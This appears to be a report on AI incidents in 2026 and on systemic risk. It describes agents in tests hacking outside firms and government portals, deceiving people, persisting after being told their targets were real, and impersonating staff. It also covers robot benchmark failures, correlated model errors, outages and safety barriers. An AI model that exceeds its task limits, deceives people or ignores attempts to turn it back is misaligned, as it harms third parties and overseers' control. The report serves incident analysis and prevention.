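| Google, May | Cybersecurity test run by Irregular | Gemini entered three companies' systems with guessed or exposed passwords | Three break-ins, with no further damage reported | Google confirmed it in September after a newspaper's inquiry |
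| Meta, disclosed in August | Cybersecurity test run by Irregular | A model reached the internet and hacked another company | One break-in | Meta disclosed it |
| Australia, 18 June | Training or evaluation of an OpenAI agent | The agent entered a public portal for Medicare statistics | The government says the agent accessed no personal information | The prime minister announced it on 24 September |
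| Philadelphia, 18 July | Inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder | None, because the site marked the tip as spam | Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October |
| India, disclosed on 15 October | Research and evaluation | Agents entered the live systems of several firms | Agents accessed business records, including personal and confidential data | The developers found it in internal reviews |

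The Google and Meta cases add less evidence than they seem to, because Irregular ran the tests for both companies as well as for Anthropic. Irregular's spokesperson said Meta's case involved the same test environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. Much of this group of accidents may therefore result from how one supplier set up its tests.

The Philadelphia case involved one of Anthropic's smaller models and no hacking. The model had to invent an example task for a web page, but the form on the page was real. Only a spam filter stopped its false lead from reaching a murder investigation.

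In India, none of the affected organisations had detected the agents. One had stored important passwords as readable text. As in the PocketOS deletion, a valid password makes an agent look like an authorised user, which is probably one reason victims so rarely notice. An unnamed official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the damage was limited because the two companies reported the incident in time. The early report may have prevented further access, but the records were no longer confidential.

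Most known cases came to light because a developer searched its own records. Accidents at companies that haven't searched would mostly remain unknown, so the true number is probably higher. Outsiders have found a few cases. The research lab Transluce reported failed attempts to hack the civil rights office of the US Education Department, apparently by OpenAI's agents. It also found failed attempts to hack Canada's national archives, but could not confidently link them to OpenAI. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) mentions an agent that altered another organisation's database.

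Disclosure is often slow. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the Medicare incident, which became public 98 days after it happened. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), the security company Manifold counted 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, including some outside training and testing, and found a median delay of 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Manifold sells protection against such incidents, but it based its count on public reports that others can check.

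### Security lapses or misbehaving models?

The Associated Press reports that critics of the industry see these accidents as security lapses by the companies. There is good evidence for this, since OpenAI restarted its tests after agents had taken over an internal service, and Anthropic and Irregular didn't check whether their test machines were online. Schneier asks why OpenAI is not facing charges under US computer-crime law, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, a student's experimental program that disabled thousands of computers in 1988.

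The comparison is fair in one respect, because OpenAI ran the experiment and other people suffered from it. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he didn't mean to disable them, while nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also sees no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

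The opposing view is that secure sandboxes only hide the real problem, which is that models ignore the limits of their tasks. AISI's case is the best evidence for this view because the agents' internet access was intentional, so a sandbox failure can't explain what they did. AISI had not explicitly forbidden the agents to deceive people, and it isn't certain when the agents understood that their targets were real. But according to the Associated Press, Anthropic's later review found that Mythos 5 was hard to turn back once it had started attacking. Telling the model that its targets were real developers did little to change this, so a false belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain its persistence.

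Both explanations are partly right. A working sandbox would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three cases, but not AISI's. Models that kept within the limits of their task would not have caused the Hugging Face attack, AISI's case or, probably, the break-ins by Opus 4.7. They might still have caused the other two Anthropic cases, in which the models had false information about where they were.

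They also overlap, because companies are responsible for how they train their models. OpenAI found that training had rewarded attempts to probe hidden files and system settings, and that these attempts became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. The August investigation did not cover this, so the link between training and the attack is still OpenAI's own finding.

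The models' conduct matters more in released products, because a customer's agent often needs internet access and working passwords, so there may be no sandbox to repair. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own measurement on a single test. If models compromised systems in half of all runs without these protections, they would still do so in up to one in 200 runs with them.

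### Pauses in training and testing

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. By that day, OpenAI had stopped nearly all work with the family of research models behind the Hugging Face attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company tested safeguards on smaller runs. Anthropic also paused some training and evaluations after finding unauthorised actions by its agents (International Business Times, *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents*, 1 September 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. These decisions delayed the companies'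 work in a competitive market, so they are better evidence of concern than a public statement would be, but they don't show that the models became safer.

Accidents also continued elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October in which agents run by Trajectory Labs, a testing company, probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. The agents accessed no private data. A Russian news report, andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), adds that Trajectory Labs was testing how far the agents would go. It had asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to give up, and about 40 went to Epoch AI's live website. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could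 not confirm this. Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic could not have prevented these events, because another company ran the test, apparently with another developer's model.

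## Failures in robots, vehicles and physical infrastructure

The accidents in the last two sections damaged data, services and other people's computer systems. A model's output can also move a robot arm, a car or a valve, which makes mistakes harder to correct.

Railway could restore PocketOS's database because a copy survived, but an injury to a worker's hand may be permanent. Robots also have less time to act. A coding agent can take a minute to decide how to edit a file because the file usually won't change in the meantime. A robot arm moving at one metre per second travels 50 centimetres in half a second, so a command that was right when the model produced it may be wrong when it reaches the arm. Robots also have to estimate where things are from blurred images and imprecise joint sensors, whereas a coding agent can read a file's exact contents.

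A software agent that is unsure can usually stop and ask without making anything worse. Stopping is also safe for many robot arms, but not for one holding a heavy load over somebody, or for a car in the middle of a junction.

### From camera image to motor command

The general-purpose approach to robotics uses vision-language-action models. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) describes them as models that turn camera images, a written instruction and readings of the robot's own position directly into motor commands. Developers usually start with a model that already handles pictures and text, then train it further on examples of robots doing tasks. In symbols, the model $\pi_\theta$ calculates

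$$(a_t, \dots, a_{t+k-1}) = \pi_\theta(I_t, \ell, q_t)$$

Here $I_t$ is the set of camera images at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $q_t$ is the measured position of the joints and gripper. Each $a$ is a small movement, such as "one centimetre forward, gripper open", and the model produces several at once. Some models output movements as tokens, much as a language model outputs words. Others start from random numbers and refine them in several passes into a smooth sequence of movements. Ordinary control software then drives the motors, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats. As with a coding agent, a wrong action changes the model's next input.

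In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) disrupted this cycle at five points: the camera images, the instruction, the position readings, the commands sent to the motors, and the surroundings. They gave seven models 40 simulated household tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. They applied 22 disturbances, one at a time, at three strengths and from five starting set-ups per task. Including 200 undisturbed runs for each model, there were 93,800 runs.

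The models completed between 79% and 97% of the tasks without disturbances, and between 40% and 63% with them. The table shows how much of a model's normal success rate remained under some of the most damaging disturbances, as a share of that rate.

| Disturbance | Average of seven models | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something blocks part of the camera's view | 33% | 23% | 44% |
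| Errors in the measured position of the gripper | 39% | 29% | 51% |
| Motion blur | 46% | 2% | 69% |
| Delayed commands | 48% | 42% | 59% |
| Extra, distracting instructions | 49% | Under 1% | 72% |

A model's success rate under normal conditions was a poor guide to its success rate with disturbances. AVA-VLA and CogACT completed 95% and 94% of the tasks normally, but only 50% and 58% with disturbances. Testing with only plain instructions would not have revealed that adding a single distracting clause made AVA-VLA and one other model fail almost every time. The other five models kept at least 60% of their normal success rate when the clause was added.

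Every model performed worse with delays, and longer delays made performance worse still. Delays also reduced performance more than losing some of the commands did, probably because a robot that misses a command stays roughly where it was, whereas a late command was calculated for a position the arm has already left.

The figures don't predict how often a robot would fail in a real kitchen. Chen and colleagues gave every type of disturbance equal weight, including severe ones such as a mask covering 40% of the image. They also used a simulator and disturbed only one thing at a time.

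### What robot models learn, and how fast they improve

Some models fail because they have memorised a scene. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position could reduce success from 95% to below 30%. When they deleted the instruction, one leading model did about as well on a group of tasks. When they told models to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the models still tended to reach for the soup, so a user can't correct such a robot by giving it a clearer instruction.

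A newer model, ABot-M0, has improved greatly on these results. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that it completed 97% of the standard simulated tasks and 80% of the altered ones from *LIBERO-Plus*, without extra training on the alterations.

Success rates on physical robots can be much lower than in simulation. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports tests on 11 tasks with a real robot arm, where its own model succeeded 33.6% of the time and π0.5, a well-known rival, 12.7%. In Chen and colleagues' study, π0.5 completed 97% of the undisturbed simulated tasks. This contrast shows that a high score in a simulator is weak evidence that a robot is ready for work, though it doesn't measure how much harder the real world is, because the tasks were different.

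### Completed tasks that broke a safety rule

A robot's success rate doesn't measure how often it does damage, because a robot can complete its task unsafely, as the airline agent did when it skipped an identity check. For example, a robot might knock over a glass while putting away a mug.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether simulated robots followed safety rules as well as whether they completed their tasks. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot pressed on something with a force of more than 200 newtons (roughly the weight of 20 kilograms), moved a nearby object by more than 5 millimetres, or tilted what it was carrying by more than 15 degrees. The researchers left out rules that conflicted with the task, such as the tilt limit when the robot had to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

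Fifteen models completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, but each broke a rule in 18–28% of runs. In a separate set of kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful runs were unsafe, depending on the model. Models with higher success rates weren't always safer. GR00T-N1.7's success rate on the tabletop tasks was 25 percentage points higher than that of the older OpenVLA-7B, but it broke rules in 28% of runs, compared with 23% for OpenVLA-7B.

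Many of these violations would be trivial in a real kitchen. Fan and colleagues also rated each run's severity from 0 (safe) to 1 (far past the limit), but pushing a nearby object by one centimetre was enough to score 1. The safest tabletop model averaged 0.104 over all its runs and was unsafe in 18% of them, so its unsafe runs averaged about 0.58. The simulations contained no people, so they don't measure how often a robot would hurt someone.

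Training can reduce the violations. When the researchers trained π0.5 to prefer runs that their rules classed as safe, its share of safe runs on one group of tasks rose from 85% to 91%.

### The factory robot that misses a worker

Maham and Küspert (2023) described a scenario in which an industrial robot hurts a worker because its model fails to recognise him. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested for a similar failure by giving GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 short image sequences from simulated homes in which a robot moved around a person. The models had to judge whether the robot was safe, had hit something or had hit the person. In a second test, they had to warn of a collision before it happened.

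The researchers scored the answers with macro-F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives each kind of event equal weight. The best model score on either test was 56%, compared with 74% for a human expert. On average across camera set-ups, the models identified 57% of imminent collisions with a person. They also raised false alarms in more than half of the cases where the robot came close but didn't touch anyone. The images of imminent human collisions came from less than 0.7 seconds before contact, so even a correct warning would help only if it arrived almost immediately.

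A monitor this unreliable shouldn't be a worker's only protection. But for the 2023 accident to happen, other safeguards would have to fail as well. International standards for industrial robots already cover limits on speed and force, minimum distances from people, and emergency stops. These safeguards rely on local sensors and simple controls that don't depend on interpreting the scene.

None of these experiments took place in a working factory, so they can't show how many factories already use general-purpose models to steer robots. In 2026, researchers were still finding basic weaknesses when they tested the models in simulated homes and on tabletops, where mistakes do little harm.

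### Power grids: advice and direct control

The 2023 power-grid scenario concerns operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from seven countries, including the US, published guidance on using AI there. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sorts a plant's systems into levels, from the equipment itself up to the offices:

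| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Provides data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers for one process or machine | Small predictive models that spot faults or balance loads |
| 2–3 | Systems for supervising a process or a whole site | Models that warn of equipment trouble or recommend actions to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that help with office processes, and analysis of plant data |

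Machine learning is already used close to the equipment, but typically as narrow models that each predict one thing. CISA places large language models mainly in the business systems, where they may work on data exported from the plant. A general-purpose model that runs a power grid, as Maham and Küspert imagined, would be far from normal practice. CISA's guidance describes typical uses without counting them, so there may be exceptions. CISA also reports that manufacturers increasingly build AI into their devices, including models that predict changes in a grid's frequency.

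Advice is usually less dangerous than direct control because a person can reject it. In one of CISA's examples, a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the agency lists the risk that staff replace a part too early. But bad advice can still cause an accident if it leads operators to believe that dangerous conditions are normal.

Too many false alarms are also a problem. Suppose a generator develops a serious fault on one day in 1,000, and a model catches 95% of these faults but also raises a false alarm on 2% of normal days. Over 1,000 days, operators can expect about one true alarm and 20 false ones. They may reasonably start to ignore the alarms, including the true one. If they follow every recommendation without checking, the model effectively has control, even if the official procedure leaves the decision to them. CISA also warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the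 skills they need to run equipment manually.

The guidance is stricter about direct control. It states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because such systems may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. It also advises operators to:

- limit AI's control of equipment when no person is involved, since problems can escalate before anyone notices
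- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control
- send data out of the plant's network for analysis, so that the AI system has no permanent access to the network
- test AI on separate equipment before connecting it to a live plant

This is advice to operators, who may not follow it. It also doesn't explain how a person should supervise a system that acts faster than people can react. For an active controller, CISA suggests automatic thresholds and points at which a person has to step in, but some faults will happen too quickly for anyone to do so.

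### The stalled robotaxis in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo had a large fleet of driverless taxis on the streets. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* that more than 1,500 of them stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One or more delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

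The Waymo case shows how a cautious design can cause harm when a machine can't safely wait. It doesn't show how often general-purpose models fail, because Waymo's system only drives cars.

*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, which may have made it harder for cars to reach anyone.

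A small shortage of staff can cause a long queue. Suppose remote workers can answer 60 requests a minute and the cars normally send 20. If a power cut raises that to 80, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and each new request takes ten minutes to reach a person. Waymo has refused to disclose how many cars each remote worker handles, so outsiders can't calculate how large an emergency its staff could manage.

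Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over. It has since given them more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with less delay. This should shorten the queue for human checks, but it also removes some of the checks Waymo had introduced as a precaution. CISA has good reasons to recommend human approval, but it works only if enough people are available when many machines need them at once.

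### Can a separate safety layer make the models usable?

Critics of using general-purpose models in safety-critical control can point out that nobody can show the models are safe enough. Testing can't establish failure rates as low as aviation requires, and engineers can't make up for this by reading a model's weights. CISA adds that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for infrastructure, that auditors may be unable to trace their decisions, and that existing technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing. Some models may also be too slow for equipment that needs a response within a fixed time.

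An AI model doesn't have to be safe by itself if an independent layer, simple enough for engineers to check, can block its dangerous commands. If the model issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours and the layer misses one in 1,000 of them, an accident should happen about once in a million hours. Engineers would then need to prove much less about the model.

*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) offers some experimental support for adding a guard that steps in when a collision seems likely. It tested such a guard on five systems that guide a simulated robot through rooms according to spoken-style instructions. The guard reduced the number of steps with a collision by 62–98% and raised the share of completed journeys by 7–29 percentage points. But a collision in this test stopped the robot from moving forward, so avoiding collisions naturally helped it arrive. A 62% reduction also leaves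 more than a third of those collisions in place, far more than one miss in 1,000.

The calculation above also assumes that the model and the layer fail independently. If both use the same camera, a dirty lens can keep both from detecting a worker. The layer can only block dangers that somebody has defined. Engineers can set a maximum force, but a rule against putting the wrong chemical into a tank works only if the layer can identify the chemicals.

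The reply is convincing for a robot arm that can simply stop when someone comes near. It is weaker for a car in traffic and weaker still for a power grid, where cutting the supply may endanger people. There, the layer needs a safe alternative that works without the model, such as conventional automation, and operators have to maintain it.

### The US outages of November 2026

When AI is widely used, an infrastructure failure can easily look like an AI accident. In mid-November 2026, a fault in US air traffic communications grounded flights across the country and caused more than 18,000 cancellations. Microsoft's email and office services failed at about the same time, and problems at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and other organisations followed within days. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated an unnamed expert's theory that advanced AI was overwhelming older systems, but according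 to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026*, he offered no technical evidence.

Early investigations pointed to ordinary faults. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* reports that Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect introduced in July that went unnoticed until increased traffic exposed it. The company said AI agents were not involved. The aviation investigation focused on a router that a contractor installed in Arkansas. After the installation, about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overloaded old equipment. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related".

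Both findings were preliminary, and some experts wanted a fuller investigation. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Senator Mark Warner suggests an indirect connection to AI, which finds security flaws so quickly that companies are under pressure to repair many systems at once. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) reports a similar view among security specialists. Rushed repairs could plausibly cause outages, but investigators had not shown that they caused either of these two. Even if rushed repairs were the cause, the mistake would have been in the repair work, and no AI model would have been controlling the equipment that failed.

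## How one failure spreads to many systems

Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that the outages of November 2026 affected United Airlines, the hotel chain Marriott and a classified network at the US National Security Agency, among others. The companies and the government said they had no evidence that the disruptions were linked, although they looked like one failure that had spread.

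A failure can spread only if something connects the systems, and general-purpose models can connect them in three ways. Many applications can inherit a flaw from the same model, many services can stop when a provider they all depend on fails, and one system can take another's wrong output as its input.

### One model behind many applications

The legal scholar Noam Kolt points out that many applications are built on the same few general-purpose models, so one model's failure could do harm in many places. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several systems fail from one shared cause. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users this way in April 2025.

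Suppose 1,000 companies each use an agent that has a 1% chance of failing badly on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten companies have a bad day every day, and the number almost never exceeds 25. If all the agents share a model and fail together, nothing happens on 99% of days, and on the remaining 1% all 1,000 companies fail at once. The average is ten a day in both cases, but repair staff who can help 25 companies at a time would cope with the first pattern and be overwhelmed by the second. (Sharing a model also has an advantage, because one repair fixes every application.)

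Shared flaws also weaken checking. If a company has two models inspect every payment, and each misses 5% of the bad ones independently, both miss only $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$. If they miss the same payments, they still miss 5% together, and the second model has added nothing. In general, if each checker misses a share $p$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

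Even a modest correlation of 0.3 gives about 1.7%, nearly seven times the figure for independent checkers.

### How often different models make the same mistake

An obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They took existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, covering 71 models on Stanford's HELM and 349 on one run by Hugging Face. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

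| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Buying from a second company reduced shared errors only slightly. On the HELM benchmark, models from different companies agreed on errors about 2 percentage points less often than comparable models from the same company. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of their shared errors, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also had more errors in common.

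Some of this agreement probably comes from the tests rather than the models. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than if they guessed at random. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had failed. All 37 chose the same answer on one question, and 36 did on each of six others. The paper concludes that flaws in the test caused such agreement.

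Flawed questions could also help explain why accurate models seem to share more errors. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 3% of a test's questions. Those questions could account for at most 7.5% of the apparent errors of a model marked wrong on 40% of the test, but up to 30% for a model marked wrong on 10%. Accurate models would agree on them because they would all give the right answer and be marked wrong.

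Newer evidence still suggests that voting among models has limits. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 99.6% of the time. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair because weaker models also voted, but the majority was often wrong even when some model had the right answer, as at least one did on 98.4% of questions.

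A second model is a poor check on a misconception that both models learned, but it is probably more useful against erratic mistakes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that irrelevant text made different models fail on different questions, so a second model may well correctly answer a question that the first got wrong by chance.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by twenty firms. Each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had chosen at random, only $0.75^{20} \approx 0.3\%$ of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none, though some of them may have been unsuitable. In a further simulation, firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen ones did. A firm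 that picks a worse model for variety may therefore lose more than it gains.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

A model can disrupt the systems that depend on it by going down, as well as by giving wrong answers. On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within about an hour and a half. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* puts Anthropic's first report of errors at 6:23 am Pacific time. Grok failed at about 6:30, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex followed at about 7:43. Grok's outage was the longest, at three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

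The effects reached products that other organisations run. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says that Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS had used, blamed its problems on Grok and Claude. Duke University's service notice *AI* (2026) warned staff and students about trouble with any application that relied on OpenAI's models. A product that relies on another company's model can fail even if its own code and servers are working.

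The Claude and Grok outages may have had a common cause. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "compute partners". Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceXAI, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not said whether the Memphis outage affected Claude. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited only an "infrastructure issue" and that OpenAI blamed its own routing error.

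Some users suspected that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Nobody has confirmed this, but it is possible. Suppose three providers each receive 100 requests a second and can handle up to 130. If one fails and its users divide evenly between the other two, each receives 150 and fails too. OpenAI (2026) describes a smaller overload on 14 July, when a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to too few servers and disrupted the service for about 40 minutes.

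Two AI services are also more likely to fail on the same day by coincidence than it seems. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports 51 major disruptions in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. It counts one for each day on which users' complaints about a service exceeded ten times the normal number. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for two. If Claude has trouble on 39 days out of 90, any day when ChatGPT has trouble has a 43% chance of being one of them, even if the failures are unrelated. Failures that begin within an hour or two of each other are better evidence of a link, but not proof.

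### When one system's output becomes another's input

A wrong output that looks normal is harder to notice than an outage, and it can pass into another system, which may act on it and pass the result on. In AISI's tests, for example, one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. Kolt describes a similar effect in programming, where models given buggy code are more likely to write new buggy code.

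How far an error travels depends on how many further errors each one causes. Call that number $r$. If it is below 1, a single error leads to an average total of

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

errors, including the first. Suppose an online shop's agent records a wrong price, and each system that holds the error sends it to three others. If every recipient catches 80% of errors, $r$ is 0.6 and the total is 2.5. If every recipient catches only 60%, $r$ is 1.2, and the error keeps multiplying until it runs out of systems or somebody stops it. Recipients that use the same model as the sender may catch fewer errors, because they are likely to share its misconceptions.

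### Fast feedback in financial markets

Trading programs react to prices and volumes that other trading programs produce, often faster than people can follow. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by the two US market regulators describes a program that a large investor used to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

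High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster. In a simplified model, if others trade each contract $k$ times, each contract the program sells leads it to sell $0.09k$ more. Once $k$ exceeds about 11, each sale causes more than one further sale. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover. Experts still dispute how much the large order contributed.

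The flash crash involved narrow programs with fixed rules, whereas a crash caused by general-purpose models is hypothetical. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned that AI could make firms' trading more alike and leave many of them dependent on a few suppliers. The Bank of England raised similar concerns in 2025, including that firms with similar models could take similar positions and then worsen a crisis by reacting in the same way.

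The results of Kim and colleagues make this scenario more plausible, but answering test questions is very different from trading. Language models are also too slow for trades that take a fraction of a millisecond. They seem more likely to affect decisions that firms make over minutes or days, such as which shares to sell after bad news, which would give people more time to notice a failure.

### Perrow's normal accidents

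The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He was not claiming that such accidents are frequent, only that they follow from two properties of the system:

- **Complex interactions:** parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see.
- **Tight coupling:** one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to step in.

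His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room made it appear closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators misunderstood the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, which made the accident worse.

Perrow's argument applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely harms another within minutes. Operators of a system with both properties face conflicting demands, because unexpected interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures. Perrow also warned that adding safety devices can create new interactions. For instance, an application that automatically switches to another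 model provider during an outage may send the new model instructions that nobody has tested on it.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, apply the theory to general-purpose AI and infer that severe incidents are inevitable over time. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because any accident with a fixed annual chance above zero will eventually happen. An accident with a 1% annual chance is 63% likely to happen within a century, but one with a 0.1% annual chance is only about 10% likely to happen in that time. The theory is hard to test because it doesn't provide the rate and there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling.

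Current AI deployments vary widely in how well they fit Perrow's description. Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 were complex, since removing one workaround exposed a separate bug. The PocketOS agent was tightly coupled to the company's data, so a single command deleted all of it in seconds. A chatbot that drafts an email for a person to read is only loosely coupled to other systems, and under Perrow's theory there is no reason to expect it to cause a disaster.

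### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Some organisations have run dangerous, complex systems for years with very few serious accidents. Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants from the 1980s onwards. They found that these organisations trained constantly, used overlapping checks, and were willing to let the person who knew most decide, whatever their rank. On a carrier, even the most junior member of the deck crew can suspend flight operations, and is expected to if something looks wrong.

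Perrow's supporters answer that a good record may partly reflect luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found many dangerous near misses in the US military's handling of nuclear weapons, even though it had avoided an accidental detonation. The two accounts are partly compatible, because good organisation can make accidents much rarer without making them impossible.

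AI companies have adopted some of these habits, such as searching their own records for unreported accidents. But while a single crew member with doubts can stop flights on an aircraft carrier, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its expert testers' doubts.

The Berkeley researchers' examples also had advantages that AI deployments mostly lack. Carrier crews and plant operators worked with equipment that changed slowly and that engineers understood in detail. AI companies replace their models every few months and can't fully explain how any of them behaves. A carrier also has one chain of command, whereas the PocketOS deletion involved four companies, none of which was responsible for the whole system. Nobody was watching all of it when the agent sent its command.

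## Limiting damage and learning from accidents

Engineers who build dangerous systems assume that some parts will fail and design the rest so that a failure does little harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply this approach to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. In engineering, dependability is how far people can justifiably rely on a system.

Engineers who build aircraft software mainly try to prevent faults, and they back up their tests with a nearly complete understanding of how the software works. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody understands a trained model this well, so preventing faults can't be the main strategy. Safety should depend instead on simpler parts around the model, which catch its errors or help people recover from them. Engineers already use similar methods for bought-in software of uncertain quality, for example in cars.

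Governments also increasingly base their advice on the assumption that incidents will happen. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on adopting agents. According to a passage from it quoted by TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable".

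### Which barriers would have saved PocketOS's data

A single command deleted PocketOS's database, so it is fairly easy to work out what each barrier would have changed.

Narrow permissions would have prevented the deletion. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, advises developers to give an agent only the access its task requires. PocketOS's token was for managing web addresses, but Railway didn't offer tokens limited to particular actions. PocketOS could have written a small program that held the token and passed on only permitted commands. Writing one takes some work for each service an agent uses, and the agent will sometimes get stuck without a permission it needs.

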